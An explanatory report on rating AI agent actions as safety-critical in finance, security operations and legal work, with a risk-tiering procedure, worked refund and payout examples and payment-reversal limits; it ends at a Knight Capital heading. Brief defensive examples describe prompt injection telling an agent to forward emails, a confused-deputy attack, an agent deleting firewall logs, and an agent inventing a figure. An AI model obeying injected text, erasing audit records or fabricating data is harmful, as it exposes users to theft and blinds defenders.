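# Which AI agent actions are safety-critical in finance, security operations and legal work, and how to set an allowed action set

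## What an AI agent's actions are, and what "safety-critical" means

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses steps towards a goal and carries them out through tools, which are other software that can search a database, send an email or move money. Businesses use agents to pay invoices, disable user accounts and prepare court filings. A person still decides whether to follow a chatbot's bad advice, but an agent that pays the wrong supplier has already sent the money.

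Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) found no consensus on what counts as an AI agent when it wrote its guidance for companies. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) therefore lists common features: some independent planning, deciding and acting, over several steps, towards a goal that a user sets. *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), from the four UK regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), uses a stricter definition. It says that looking things up does not make a system an agent, since many ordinary assistants can search the web, and that an agent uses what it finds inside a loop of planning and acting. For sorting dangerous actions from harmless ones, a system's tools matter more than its label, because an "assistant" with access to the company bank account can do as much damage as an "agent" with the same access.

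### From request to effect

A language model only produces text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The developer gives the model a list of tools and the arguments each one takes. When a tool would help, the model outputs a tool call, which is a structured request that names the tool and fills in the arguments. Ordinary software then runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation for the model to read. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same sequence for OpenAI's models.

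In the stock example from Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, a user asks about the weather in San Francisco. The application passes the question to the model with a description of a tool named get_weather. The model outputs a call to get_weather with the location set to "San Francisco, CA". Nothing has happened outside the conversation yet. The application's code then runs the tool and returns a result, 15 degrees Celsius and partly cloudy, which the model puts into a sentence for the user. If the model had picked the wrong city, the user would have asked again.

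A tool that sends bank transfers works the same way as get_weather. The model only generates a request, and a separate program sends the transfer, so a developer can make that program inspect the request and refuse it. However, the program does not always belong to the company that deploys the agent. For example, Anthropic runs some of the tools it offers on its own servers.

An agent repeats this loop many times. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes an agent that files receipts from a business trip. It transcribes each photo, extracts the amount and vendor, picks an expense category and submits the claim. Then the expense system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent does not know the cap, so it may stop and ask whether to fetch the expense policy from the shared drive before it tries again. Nobody scripted this step, and a developer cannot script every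 path an agent might take through a task. But the list of tools is finite, so it makes sense to judge what an agent may do one action at a time.

### Reading and writing

In this report, an action is a tool call together with its arguments and its effect on the world. All three parts matter because an agent can use the same email tool to remind a colleague about lunch or to accept a supplier's terms, and the same payment tool to send $40 or $400,000.

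The simplest way to divide actions is into reading and writing. An agent that can only read a database cannot change it. Anthropic lets users of its Claude apps set permissions this way. For example, a user might always allow the agent to read a calendar but require approval before it sends an invitation.

Agent tools that change things are becoming more common. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, examined 177,436 publicly available tools built for the Model Context Protocol, the dominant open standard for connecting agents to other software. It divided them into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which change something. Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, though a downloaded tool may go unused. Most action tools serve medium-stakes work such as editing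 files, but Stein highlights financial transactions as a fast-growing area with potentially high stakes.

Writing more makes an agent only somewhat more dangerous, because a user can undo most writes. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls from the company's customers and judged 0.8% of actions, or about 8,000, to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The sample covers a single model provider, and nearly half of it is software engineering, so it includes few of the payments and account changes that matter most here.

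Actions that only read data are not always safe. An agent that shows a patient's file to the wrong person has disclosed it, even though it changed nothing. In the same study, Claude scored each call for risk from 1 to 10, and retrieving medical records averaged 4.4 while autonomous cryptocurrency trading averaged 2.2. This seemingly odd ordering may reflect the data more than the two activities, because Anthropic could not tell whether anyone had really executed the trades. Even so, it is a reason not to approve every read-only action without review.

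### Action space and autonomy

Two properties of an agent are easy to run together. Its action space is everything it is technically able to do with its tools and permissions. Its autonomy is how far it can decide on its own course without a person stepping in. IMDA draws them as the two axes of a picture and places a software engineering agent in each corner:

| | Smaller action space | Larger action space |
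|---|---|---|
| **More autonomy** | Searches and reads any file to diagnose a fault; cannot write or reach external systems | Browses the web, writes code, runs tests and deploys features and fixes independently |
| **Less autonomy** | Sees lists of files but needs approval to open one; cannot write or reach the web | Browses the web and changes files, but only with approval at each step, under a fixed procedure, or both |

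An agent's action space and autonomy can vary independently because tools and permissions determine the action space, while instructions and the degree of human involvement determine the autonomy. Stein gives the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which a user can configure to carry out many steps from a single prompt. That setting changes how often a person looks at the work but adds no new tools.

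In IMDA's list of risk factors, the scope and reversibility of an agent's actions affect how bad a failure would be, and its autonomy affects how likely a failure is. If a company makes its invoice agent ask for approval before every payment, mistaken payments should become rarer, but one that a tired approver lets through will be as large as before. If the company removes the payment tool and leaves the agent no other route to the bank, the agent cannot make a mistaken payment.

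Some agents have an action space that is hard to list. A computer use agent may have only one tool, but it uses a screen, mouse and keyboard as a person would, so it can do whatever a person could do with that computer and browser.

### Four terms from computer security

Prompt injection is text in an email, web page or file that the model mistakes for instructions. Anthropic describes an agent that searches an inbox and finds a message telling it to forward the last ten emails to a stranger. A vulnerable model might comply. An attacker can do this without a password if they can put text where the agent will read it.

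Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task needs. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other cyber security agencies from the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand, describes what can happen when an agent has more. In its scenario, an organisation gives its procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts to save trouble, and never reviews the permissions. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and gains all of the agent's access. The attacker then changes contracts and approves payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out these actions.

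An allow list names what an agent may do and blocks everything else. It therefore stops actions nobody anticipated, which a deny list lets through because it blocks only what it names. An allowed action set is an allow list of actions with conditions attached, such as a maximum amount. Allow lists need upkeep, and the Australian Signals Directorate warns that an incomplete or outdated one can leave an agent with more access than anyone intended. A line in the model's instructions is neither kind of list, because no software enforces it.

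### Where "safety-critical" comes from

"Safety-critical" is a term from system safety engineering, the discipline of finding and reducing hazards in aircraft, weapons and other complex machinery. Its best-known definition is in the US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), usually called MIL-STD-882E. An earlier edition, *MIL-STD-882A* (1977), required a programme to identify and control hazards throughout a system's life. The US Air Force cites the 2012 edition, as amended, in its rules for rating risk.

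Engineers who follow the standard place each hazard in one of four severity categories, based on its worst possible result. Any one of the results listed for a category is enough to place a hazard in it.

| Category | People | Environment | Monetary loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Irreversible significant impact | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injuries or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | Reversible significant impact | $1 million to under $10 million |
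| Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one working day | Reversible moderate impact | $100,000 to under $1 million |
| Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no working day | Minimal impact | Under $100,000 |

A function, event or component is safety-critical if its consequence falls in the top two severity categories, and "safety-related" if it falls in the bottom two. Probability doesn't affect the label. Engineers combine it with severity afterwards to get a risk level. A catastrophic hazard that is so unlikely that engineers can assume it will never occur is therefore still safety-critical, even though its risk level is only Medium.

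The Department of Defense also ranks the remedies for hazards, from most to least preferred: designing the hazard out, changing the design to reduce it, adding engineered devices that interrupt an accident, adding warning devices, and using signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. For hazards in the top two categories, engineers should avoid relying on that last group alone. A written instruction to an AI model is more like a sign or procedure than an engineered device.

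Applying the term "safety-critical" to payments, accounts and court filings extends it beyond its usual meaning. The standard defines safety as freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury, illness, environmental damage, or damage to or loss of equipment or property. That definition does not cover an employee who cannot log in or a client who has lost the right to appeal. It also fits a transfer to a fraudster poorly. The stolen money is arguably lost property, but the Department of Defense calculates monetary loss from repairs, clean-up, injuries, liabilities and fines.

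The dollar figures also don't transfer well to other organizations. A loss of $90,000 is negligible to the Pentagon but could close a small law firm. The standard does allow other thresholds, with formal approval. Its method still applies, which means judging an action by the worst it could do, fixing the cut-off beforehand, and keeping the safety-critical label even when that outcome is unlikely.

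Official guidance on agents more often uses terms other than "safety-critical". The Australian Signals Directorate refers to "high impact" and "high stakes" actions and wants a human to approve them before an agent carries them out. IMDA refers to "high-stakes" and "irreversible" actions. These terms cover much the same actions, but the guidance explains them mostly through examples, such as deleting critical records, editing sensitive data or making payments, so a company still has to decide which other actions qualify.

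### Three kinds of harm, and what is merely annoying

A safety-critical action, then, is one whose plausible worst outcome is serious financial, access or legal harm.

Financial harm is a loss of money or assets, or a debt that someone did not mean to take on. The procurement agent that approves an attacker's payments causes it directly.

Access harm occurs when someone gains access they should not have, or loses access they need. An agent that manages an inbox can cause the first kind by giving away a password, one of the mistakes that the DRCF regulators describe. An agent can cause the second kind by disabling the account of the only administrator on duty. An action can also contribute to access harm without changing anyone's access. In another scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an insider asks an update agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The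 agent does both, deleting records that defenders would need to trace an intruder.

Legal harm worsens someone's rights, duties or legal position, for example through a missed deadline, the disclosure of confidential information or an unintended contract. It often comes with financial harm. The DRCF regulators worry about shopping agents that compare offers, accept terms and pay almost simultaneously, too fast for the user to follow. Even if the seller refunds the money, the user may still be bound by the terms.

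Poor user experience differs from a safety-critical failure because the user can discard a slow, clumsy or unhelpful answer. IMDA contrasts an agent that executes financial transactions with one that summarises internal meetings. A bad summary wastes a few minutes of its reader's time.

Whether an agent's fault is safety-critical depends on whether the user can discard the result, so the same fault can be minor in one task and serious in another. If an agent misreads a date in a draft chronology, a lawyer can correct it, but if it enters that date in the calendar the firm relies on for court deadlines, the client may lose the case. Similarly, a delay is irritating in a restaurant search but more serious when the agent has to lock a stolen account.

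Some actions fall between annoyance and serious harm, in a middle group that roughly matches the standard's "safety-related". For example, a shop's agent that wrongly refuses a $30 refund has not done anything safety-critical, but the customer is $30 short and cannot discard the decision. The refusal may feel like ordinary bad service to the customer, and the DRCF regulators note that contesting it may be difficult.

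## How to test whether an action is safety-critical

Anyone with an agent's tool list and permissions can rate its actions without knowing much about the model. The main rule in the procedure below is to judge an action by the worst harm it could cause, which comes from the Department of Defense standard. The procedure adds questions that matter more for software than for weapons, such as how many times an agent can repeat a mistake before someone notices.

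### The procedure

1. List every tool the agent can call and every argument each tool takes. The software's configuration is a better source than the project plan, because tools often come bundled with others that nobody asked for. For a computer use agent, list the programs and websites its login can reach.
2. Assume the worst arguments each tool accepts. If the payment software takes any account number and any amount up to $10,000, the action to rate is a $10,000 payment to a thief. A lower cap counts only if software outside the model enforces it.
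3. Trace the effect to the first person or system outside the agent. A person may be able to read the result and discard it. If the first stop is a system that passes the result on automatically, keep tracing until a person can stop it or the harm occurs.
4. Name the harm: financial, access or legal. If none of these fits and someone can throw the result away, the action is annoying at worst and the rating can stop here.
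5. Rate severity, reversibility, reach and time to detection. Severity is the harm from a single call. Reversibility covers who can undo it, by when and at what cost. Reach is how many people, accounts or records the agent can affect, and time to detection is how long it can go on before anyone notices.
6. Assign a tier. Three are enough for most companies: safety-critical, safety-related for the middle group, and minor. The company should set the cut-offs before it rates anything, or people will be tempted to move them to suit a tool they already like.

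The four ratings in step 5 belong together because harm can grow until someone stops it. For money, a rough formula is:

worst loss = amount per call × calls per hour × hours until someone stops the agent − money recovered

Access and legal harm seldom reduce to a sum like this. A single missed appeal deadline can be serious with no repetition at all.

The list does not include likelihood, and neither does the Department of Defense's test for "safety-critical". The Australian Signals Directorate, however, recommends classifying agents' actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. A company still needs to consider likelihood when choosing safeguards, but it is hard to estimate for a new agent because nobody has watched the agent for long.

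### Why the worst permitted case sets the tier

Refund logs mostly record honest customers, so a shop whose typical refund is $30 could have six months of logs without a bad refund and still be at risk of a larger fraudulent one. An attacker who succeeds with a prompt injection chooses the tool's arguments, so the most likely refund becomes the largest amount the tool accepts. The Australian Signals Directorate calls this the "confused deputy" pattern, in which someone with few permissions manipulates an agent that has many.

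Honest mistakes can be extreme too. An agent that drops a decimal point turns a refund of $45.00 into one of $4,500.

The tier also determines how much protection an action gets. A company that rates its refund tool by the typical case will protect it as if it could lose only $30, and that protection will be too weak in the rare case where the loss could be much larger.

Almost any tool could cause a catastrophe in some imaginable scenario, and the label "safety-critical" is useless if it applies to every tool. For example, an agent could accept a ruinous contract by email. The word "plausible" in the definition helps a little, because it excludes disasters that require several independent safeguards to fail at once. Nobody has to assume that the bank's software will fail to enforce its own transfer limit.

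More often, though, a surprisingly high rating means that the tool is too broad. The company can replace the general email tool with one that sends a few fixed templates to the address on file, and then rate the new tool. But someone has to build the narrower tool, and the agent becomes less flexible.

### A retailer's refund agent

A hypothetical online retailer also lets independent sellers trade on its site. Its refund agent has separate tools to read an order, draft a reply, issue a refund and change a payout account, which is the bank account that receives a customer's refund or a seller's weekly takings. The retailer has decided in advance that losing $25,000 or leaking 100 customers' details would be serious.

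| Action | Worst case the tool allows | Who can undo it | When someone notices | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an order | Whoever is chatting sees any customer's name, address and purchases | Nobody | Perhaps never | Safety-critical |
| Draft a reply | An employee receives a draft that promises money the shop doesn't owe | The employee, at no cost, before sending it | On reading it | Minor |
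| Issue a refund | The agent pays $500 at a time on orders that deserve no refund | Staff can ask for the money back, but recipients may refuse | Monday morning | Safety-critical |
| Change a payout account | A thief receives a seller's weekly takings of $40,000 | Finance staff, at no cost, until Friday's payout; afterwards they have to chase the thief | When the seller misses the money | Safety-critical |

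The refund rating comes from the formula. The tool accepts up to $500 per call, the agent can make 60 calls an hour, and nobody looks at the refund report for the 60 hours between 8 pm on Friday and 8 am on Monday. The agent could therefore pay out $500 × 60 calls per hour × 60 hours = $1.8 million, if the shop's account holds that much.

The trace for a payout account change has to continue to the bank. No money moves when the agent makes the change, but the first system outside the agent stores the new account number and uses it to pay sellers automatically every Friday. The worst arguments also matter here, because the software accepts a seller's identification number even though the retailer meant the tool for customers.

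Three of the help desk's four tools are safety-critical, but the retailer can reduce that number with two small software changes. If the lookup software returns only the logged-in customer's orders, reading an order becomes minor. The retailer can also set the payment software to limit total refunds to $2,000 a day. The weekend touches four calendar dates, so the worst loss falls to $8,000 and the refund tool becomes safety-related.

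A cap won't work for the payout tool, which has no amount to limit. The retailer could make the software reject sellers' numbers, or it could remove the tool and have a person handle the few customers who change banks.

### Rating a whole field or a single action

Some organisations rate risk by field instead, so that everything in finance is high-risk and everything in marketing is not. This is quick, and a compliance team can do it before anyone has chosen the tools. However, it gives an agent that can only look up a bank balance the same rating as one that can empty the account, and it misses a marketing agent that can spend the whole advertising budget.

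The EU's AI Act rates the risk of particular uses of AI rather than whole fields. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment, law enforcement and access to essential services. The Act allows these uses but sets requirements for them, such as human oversight.

Those requirements do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, sets a start date of 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly. If such a system is meant for public authorities, however, it must comply by 2 August 2030.

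The EU AI Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation, a system qualifies if its provider intends it to evaluate a person's creditworthiness or set a credit score. The Act makes an exception for detecting financial fraud, but the Commission says that fraud detection must be the system's main purpose. Its typical example is a tool that spots forged identity documents or bank statements. The credit entry also excludes systems that rate only companies and systems that only handle complaints about loan decisions.

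A bank can learn little from this about what its agents may do. One fraud agent might flag a suspicious payment for a colleague while another freezes the customer's account. Both detect fraud, so neither counts as credit scoring, but the second can leave an innocent customer unable to pay the rent.

The draft guidelines also exclude much of security operations and legal work. The Commission does not treat a tool used solely for cybersecurity as a safety component of critical infrastructure. One of its examples is a honeypot (a decoy computer system) that neutralises threats in real time. Software that helps attorneys submit documents to a court falls outside the entry on the administration of justice, because attorneys do not act on the court's behalf. An agent could therefore lock out a company's staff or miss a client's appeal deadline without counting as high-risk under either entry.

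Rating actions one at a time can also miss harms. A tool that calculates credit scores moves no money and changes no account, so an assessor in a hurry might call it a harmless read, although the score may determine whether someone gets a mortgage. Tracing the effect as far as the lender's decision corrects that mistake, but it won't reveal a bias that slightly lowers the scores of one group of applicants, because that is only visible across thousands of scores.

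The Commission also treats linked agents as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose. This stops a provider from avoiding the rules by splitting a risky system into parts that look harmless. Someone who rates tools one at a time can likewise miss the risk they pose together.

A company in the EU needs to rate both a system's purpose, which determines its legal duties, and its actions, which determine what permissions are safe. The Commission says a provider cannot make a system low-risk simply by requiring a person to take part, because that does not change the system's purpose. An approval step doesn't lower an action's tier either, because the tool still accepts the same arguments.

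### Factors and tiers already in use

IMDA offers a middle way, with factors that a company can apply to each planned use of an agent. Five of them affect how bad a failure would be:

- how much error the field and the business process can tolerate
- whether the agent can see sensitive data, especially if it remembers that data between sessions
- whether it can reach external systems
- how wide its range of actions is, and whether it can write as well as read
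- how easily someone can reverse those actions

Another five factors affect how likely a failure is: the agent's autonomy, the complexity of its task, its exposure to external systems, whether an outside party supplies or runs it, and the complexity of the whole system. External systems are in both lists because the agent can leak data to outsiders or overload their systems, and outsiders can attack the agent.

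IMDA notes that a change may be hard to reverse if it triggers further obligations, as a contract or a sale does. For example, deleting the record of a sale doesn't cancel the sale. But IMDA gives no weights or cut-offs for its factors, so two companies could apply them to the same agent and reach different conclusions. None of the factors covers how long a mistake stays hidden, which accounted for most of the difference between $500 and $1.8 million in the refund example.

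Dayos, a company in IMDA's case studies that sells software for automating business tasks, turned such questions into tiers. When it replaced its own system for internal IT requests with an agent, it scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review every step.

| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
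|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Propose a solution and carry it out once the user confirms; a reviewer audits a sample biweekly |
| 2 | 30% | Correcting links between systems, diagnosing failed connections | Diagnose the fault and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 3 | 10% | Production deployments, security changes, permission modifications | Nothing |

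Dayos retired its old system in 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees. Keeping the agent away from Tier 3 altogether is cautious, but keeping it away from Tier 1 is harder to justify.

Dayos regards everything in Tier 1 as fully reversible, meaning it can correct any error without lasting damage. In the worst case for a password reset, someone pretending to be the finance director asks for a new password. The impostor is also the user who confirms the agent's proposal, so confirmation offers no protection. Once staff know, they can change the password again in a minute, but they cannot undo the disclosure of the director's emails or be sure of recovering a payment. An audit of a sample may find the bad reset days later, or not at all.

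The access requests are even odder, because granting access normally means modifying someone's permissions, which Dayos puts in Tier 3 and forbids the agent to do.

IMDA doesn't say how the agent checks who is asking, or which systems these requests cover. Tier 1 may be reasonable if a reset code goes only to a phone that the employee registered earlier and the access requests cover only harmless applications, because those limits would reduce the worst-case damage. The ease of changing a password back would not justify the low tier. The percentages aren't reassuring either, because they measure the share of requests rather than the risk. One bad reset of an administrator's account could do more damage than all the mistaken status inquiries combined.

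Stanford's guidance for its own AI systems, *Know Your Risks*, would treat access requests more strictly, because it requires human approval for permission changes. It also requires human approval for spending, deletions, publishing, external communications, deployments and updates to systems of record, the university's official databases.

Stanford has three tiers as well:

- Low covers systems that only search, retrieve and summarise low-risk data for internal use.
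- Moderate covers systems that analyse internal business data or use tools in a limited way within a set workflow.
- High covers systems whose tool calls affect sensitive data, that work across systems of record without human oversight, or that can do things that are hard to reverse.

Some of the examples define a system by its purpose and others by its actions. Stanford lists customer service chatbots as Moderate, but a chatbot that can issue refunds also fits the description of High. A system belongs to a tier if it meets any one of that tier's criteria, so it can fit two tiers. A company that borrows the scheme should use the higher one. Stanford does capture reach well in its examples of High, such as an AI that modifies contracts "at scale".

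Stanford also sorts agents by where they work. The main risk is data leaving the university for an individual's assistant, privileged actions at scale for an internal workflow agent, and legal, regulatory and reputational trouble for an agent that deals with the public. These categories can help name the harm, though an agent that answers the public and updates internal records fits two of them.

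### Should agents do only low-risk tasks?

A much simpler policy is to "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", as the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies recommended in May 2026. This would make most of this rating unnecessary. The agencies also want controls that stop an agent approved for such tasks from moving into riskier ones.

The obvious objection is that this rules out much of what companies want agents to do, including paying invoices, disabling compromised accounts and filing court documents. The agencies' guidance is also hard to reconcile with the rule. It says agents already support mission-critical work in defence and critical infrastructure, and it recommends that high-stakes actions require agreement among several agents as well as human approval. That control would be unnecessary if agents never attempted such actions.

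The agencies may intend the rule mainly for the present. They advise organisations to start with clearly defined low-risk tasks and extend an agent's access and autonomy in stages, and to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until security standards mature. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* is more permissive. It says agents in many government settings work best in tightly scoped internal workflows, where public servants make the final decisions and authorise consequential actions.

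The low-risk rule blocks less useful work when a company applies it to individual actions rather than whole tasks. Irreversible actions were rare in Anthropic's sample of tool calls, so a ban on them might block little. But if a company forbids the whole task of paying an invoice because it ends in a payment, it also blocks the harmless steps. The company can instead let the agent match the invoice to the order and prepare the payment, and have an employee send it. This still saves much of the labour.

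Splitting the task works less well when it is urgent. If an intruder is using a stolen account at 3 am, an agent that may only recommend a response will leave the account open until someone wakes up. The agencies' recommendation is a sensible default until a company has rated its agent's actions. After that, it is too general, because it doesn't account for the limits that can make an action safer or the harm that can come from not acting.

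### Leaks, drafts, omissions and combinations

Read-only tools are easy to underrate because they can still send information outside the company in their requests. When a law firm's agent searches the web for a client's name with the words "merger" and "Friday", the search provider receives all three. IMDA warns that an agent can leak data to the outside services it uses, and that agents that share memory may pass sensitive data to less secure agents. The assessor therefore has to rate both what a read-only tool can retrieve and what an attacker could make the agent put into a request.

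Drafting is a minor action only if someone checks the draft. Bank of Singapore, another of IMDA's case studies, has agents draft memos that explain where a client's wealth came from, using tax submissions, company reports and similar documents. The agents make no decisions, and human reviewers validate the result. This arrangement is sound if the reviewers check each memo against the documents, but if they sign every memo after a glance, the agents' drafts are in effect the bank's final assessments.

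The refund agent's draft replies could also be safety-critical. An employee who sends 300 drafts a day and spends four seconds on each is not really reading them, so the test should trace the effects of a draft through to the customer, where a promise of money is a possible legal harm. IMDA suggests monitoring how often people override an agent and how quickly they respond. If nobody has rejected a draft for months, the drafts may be excellent or the employees may have stopped reading them. The company can find out by including a few deliberately bad drafts.

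Failures to act don't appear in a list of tools, because there is no tool call to rate. A tester can find them by listing the agent's duties next to its tools and asking what happens if the agent performs each duty late or never. For example, a refund agent might receive a customer's report that a thief has taken over their account and file it under general complaints. An allowed action set cannot prevent this, because it can only block actions.

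The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that agents stop and escalate to a person when they are uncertain. This is safe for a payment, which can usually wait, but locking a stolen account is urgent, so stopping is safe only if a person is available to take over. For urgent duties, the company therefore needs a separate alarm that sounds when the agent has done nothing.

Finally, a series of actions can be dangerous even when each one is tolerable alone. With the refund agent's original tools, an attacker could get the agent to change a customer's payout account and then issue a refund to it. Small refunds can also add up to a large loss. Fifty refunds of $450 total $22,500, even though each is below a $500 limit.

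A combination of actions can also cause harm without an attacker. IMDA describes a supply chain agent that makes up an inventory figure, which leads later steps to order far too much stock or too little. In another example, a support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly, while a second agent blocks refunds above a threshold. Each agent does its job, but the company may promise a customer a refund and then not pay it.

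An assessor can start by rating tools in pairs. The number of pairs grows from six for four tools to 190 for twenty, and longer chains add many more. IMDA points to taint tracing, which maps how untrusted data can move through a system's workflows. A rougher shortcut is to look first for any route from a tool that reads text from strangers to one that sends data out, moves money or changes access. If the retailer later lets its refund agent read customers' email attachments, it opens new routes of this kind and should rate its existing tools again.

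## Which actions are safety-critical in finance

Most harm in finance can be measured in dollars, which makes severity easier to estimate than in security or legal work. Reversibility is harder to estimate because it depends on the payment method. A company can recover a mistaken card payment months later but may never recover the same sum sent as cryptocurrency.

The table rates eight common actions using the procedure from the previous section. Each rating applies to a tool with no software limits except those listed in the last column.

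| Action | Plausible worst outcome | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a balance | A stranger sees a customer's savings and recent payments, and uses them to make a scam call convincing | Minor if software shows only the logged-in customer's accounts; otherwise safety-critical |
| Match an invoice to an order | The agent matches a forged invoice and the accounting system pays it | Minor if someone checks the match before payment; safety-critical if a match triggers the payment |
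| Make a payment | A thief receives the largest sum the tool accepts, repeatedly | Safety-critical, unless an enforced cap keeps the total loss small |
| Add a payee or change bank details | A thief receives every later payment meant for a supplier | Safety-critical |
| Place a trade order | The agent buys far too many shares and the firm has to sell them at a loss | Safety-critical |
| Decide a loan application | A family loses the house it was about to buy, or the bank lends money it will never see again | Safety-critical |
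| Open an account | A criminal gains somewhere to receive stolen money, or an honest applicant cannot get an account for their wages | Safety-critical |
| Advise a customer | The customer gives up a valuable pension and cannot get it back | Safety-critical if the advice goes straight to the customer; minor if an adviser really checks it first |

Customers are free to ignore financial advice, but they often ask for it because they can't judge the answer themselves, so the table includes it. *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Sheldon Mills, 2026), a review for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), found that around 26% of people trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice. Few of them know that they have no formal route to compensation if the advice is bad.

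An applicant can lose a home when a loan is refused, even though no money moves. The EU's AI Act treats credit scoring as high-risk, and US lenders must be able to give rejected applicants the specific reasons. A lender breaches the US requirement if its agent invents a plausible explanation afterwards that doesn't reflect how it reached the decision.

Account opening is hard to set limits for because its two worst outcomes, accepting a criminal and rejecting a legitimate customer, call for opposite limits. An agent that rejects every doubtful applicant keeps out more criminals, but also more recent immigrants with unusual paperwork. It is better for the agent to approve only straightforward applications, with a low limit on each new account, and pass the doubtful ones to an employee.

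### Why changed bank details can cost more than a payment

Suppose a company pays its packaging supplier $20,000 every Friday. A thief posing as the supplier emails the company to say that the supplier has changed banks, and gives a new account number. The company's agent reads the email and updates the supplier's record.

No money moves until Friday, when the company pays a genuine invoice from a supplier it has used for years, for the usual amount, and the money goes to the thief. If the supplier only chases missing payments at the end of the month, the thief receives four of them, or $80,000, and the company usually still owes the supplier that amount. If the agent accepts similar emails about ten such suppliers, the loss reaches $800,000.

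A single mistaken payment from a tool capped at $25,000 would cost the company no more than that. It would also be easier to notice than a fraudulent change of bank details, because the bank statement would show an unfamiliar name or an odd amount. After a fraudulent change, most payment controls would let a payment to the thief through, because the invoice matches the order, the amount is below the cap, and the approver recognises the supplier's name.

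But the company loses no money if it reverses the change before the next payment. Software can therefore hold all payments to the new account for several days while an employee phones the supplier. The employee has to use the number already on file, since a number in the email would reach the thief. The agent must not be able to edit that phone number or shorten the hold.

UK banks offer a further check called Confirmation of Payee, which compares the name the payer enters with the name on the receiving account. It catches many crude attempts at fraud, but helps less if the thief has opened an account under a similar name or if the agent can click past the warning.

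Adding a new payee is less dangerous in itself, because no regular payments go to that payee yet. But an agent that can both add payees and pay them can in effect send money anywhere. The company should rate the two tools as a pair.

### How long a payment stays reversible

The main payment methods differ in how someone can recover the money and how long they have to do so. The limits below are typical, but contracts and local law add exceptions.

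| Payment type | How someone can recover the money | Time limit | Who usually bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card | The cardholder disputes the charge, and the card issuer can take the money back from the merchant's bank | Often 120 days under card network rules; 60 days from the statement for a billing error on a US credit card | The merchant or the card issuer if the dispute succeeds |
| US ACH transfer | The sender's bank issues a reversal for a duplicate, a wrong amount or the wrong recipient | Five banking days after settlement | The sender, if the recipient has emptied the account |
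| US wire transfer | The bank cancels the transfer before it goes out, or asks the recipient's bank to return it | Often less than an hour; afterwards the sender has no right to the money's return | The sender, if the bank followed the agreed security procedure |
| Instant payment | The sender's bank asks the recipient's bank to return the money | Seconds; afterwards the sender has no general right of reversal | The sender in the US; in the UK, the two banks reimburse many fraud victims |
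| Cryptocurrency | The recipient sends it back, or the issuer of some coins freezes them | None once the network has confirmed the transfer | The sender |

The Automated Clearing House (ACH) is the network that US employers and companies use for wages and routine bills. Its five-day window for reversing a payment helps only if the company checks its account often. If an agent pays an invoice twice on Monday and an accountant notices on Thursday, the bank can still reverse the duplicate. If the accountant checks monthly and finds the error after the window has closed, the company has to ask the recipient to return the money. ACH reversals are also meant for correcting errors, not for undoing a purchase the buyer regrets, so a company that was tricked into authorizing a payment to a fraudster may not qualify.

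Someone rating a payment tool should compare the time limit for reversing a payment with the time the company takes to detect a mistake, because the right to reverse is no help if it expires before anyone notices the mistake.

The tool may also take the payment type as an argument. An agent that can choose between ACH, wire and cryptocurrency has to be rated as if it will always choose cryptocurrency, because a thief would. Removing the faster options makes the tool safer with little disruption. Urgent payments take longer, but an employee can still send them.

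### Separating preparation from release

Since long before AI agents, companies have guarded against bad payments by having one employee enter the payment and a second release it, so a thief has to fool or bribe both. Accountants call this separation of duties.

An agent can easily fill the first role. It can read the invoice, find the order and fill in the payment form, which is most of the work. If the company's bank gives the agent a login that can create payments but not release them, no money leaves the account until a person acts, whatever the model outputs.

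Separating payment preparation from payment release only works if the two roles have separate credentials. An agent that runs under the finance director's login can release payments, even if its instructions require it to ask for approval first. The company should also separate both roles from maintaining suppliers' bank details. Otherwise the agent can change a supplier's account number and then submit a payment to someone who releases it without knowing about the change.

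The person who releases a payment needs some evidence that did not come from the agent, such as the original invoice. If the agent misreads a $1,200 invoice as $12,000 and repeats the error in its summary, an employee who reads only the summary cannot catch it.

Software that rejects payments to unknown accounts is a stronger safeguard than a second agent that releases payments, even if that agent checks something different, such as the delivery records. A different check still makes the second agent more useful, because two agents built on the same model and reading the same forged invoice can easily make the same mistake.

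OCBC, a Singaporean banking group, applies a similar separation when its private bank, Bank of Singapore, accepts wealthy clients. Agents draft the source-of-wealth memos, and people validate them. The bank said in 2025 that its tool had cut the time to write a memo from ten days to an hour. Because drafting took most of the time, the bank can save most of it and still have people make the decision.

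The agents still influence that decision by choosing what goes into the memo. A reviewer can check a stated salary against a tax return, but will find it harder to notice that an agent left out a newspaper report about a bribery case. Reviewers need to see which documents and searches the agent used, and should run a few searches of their own. An agent that does only this job doesn't need a tool for opening an account or marking a client as approved.

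### Knight Capital and limits on trading

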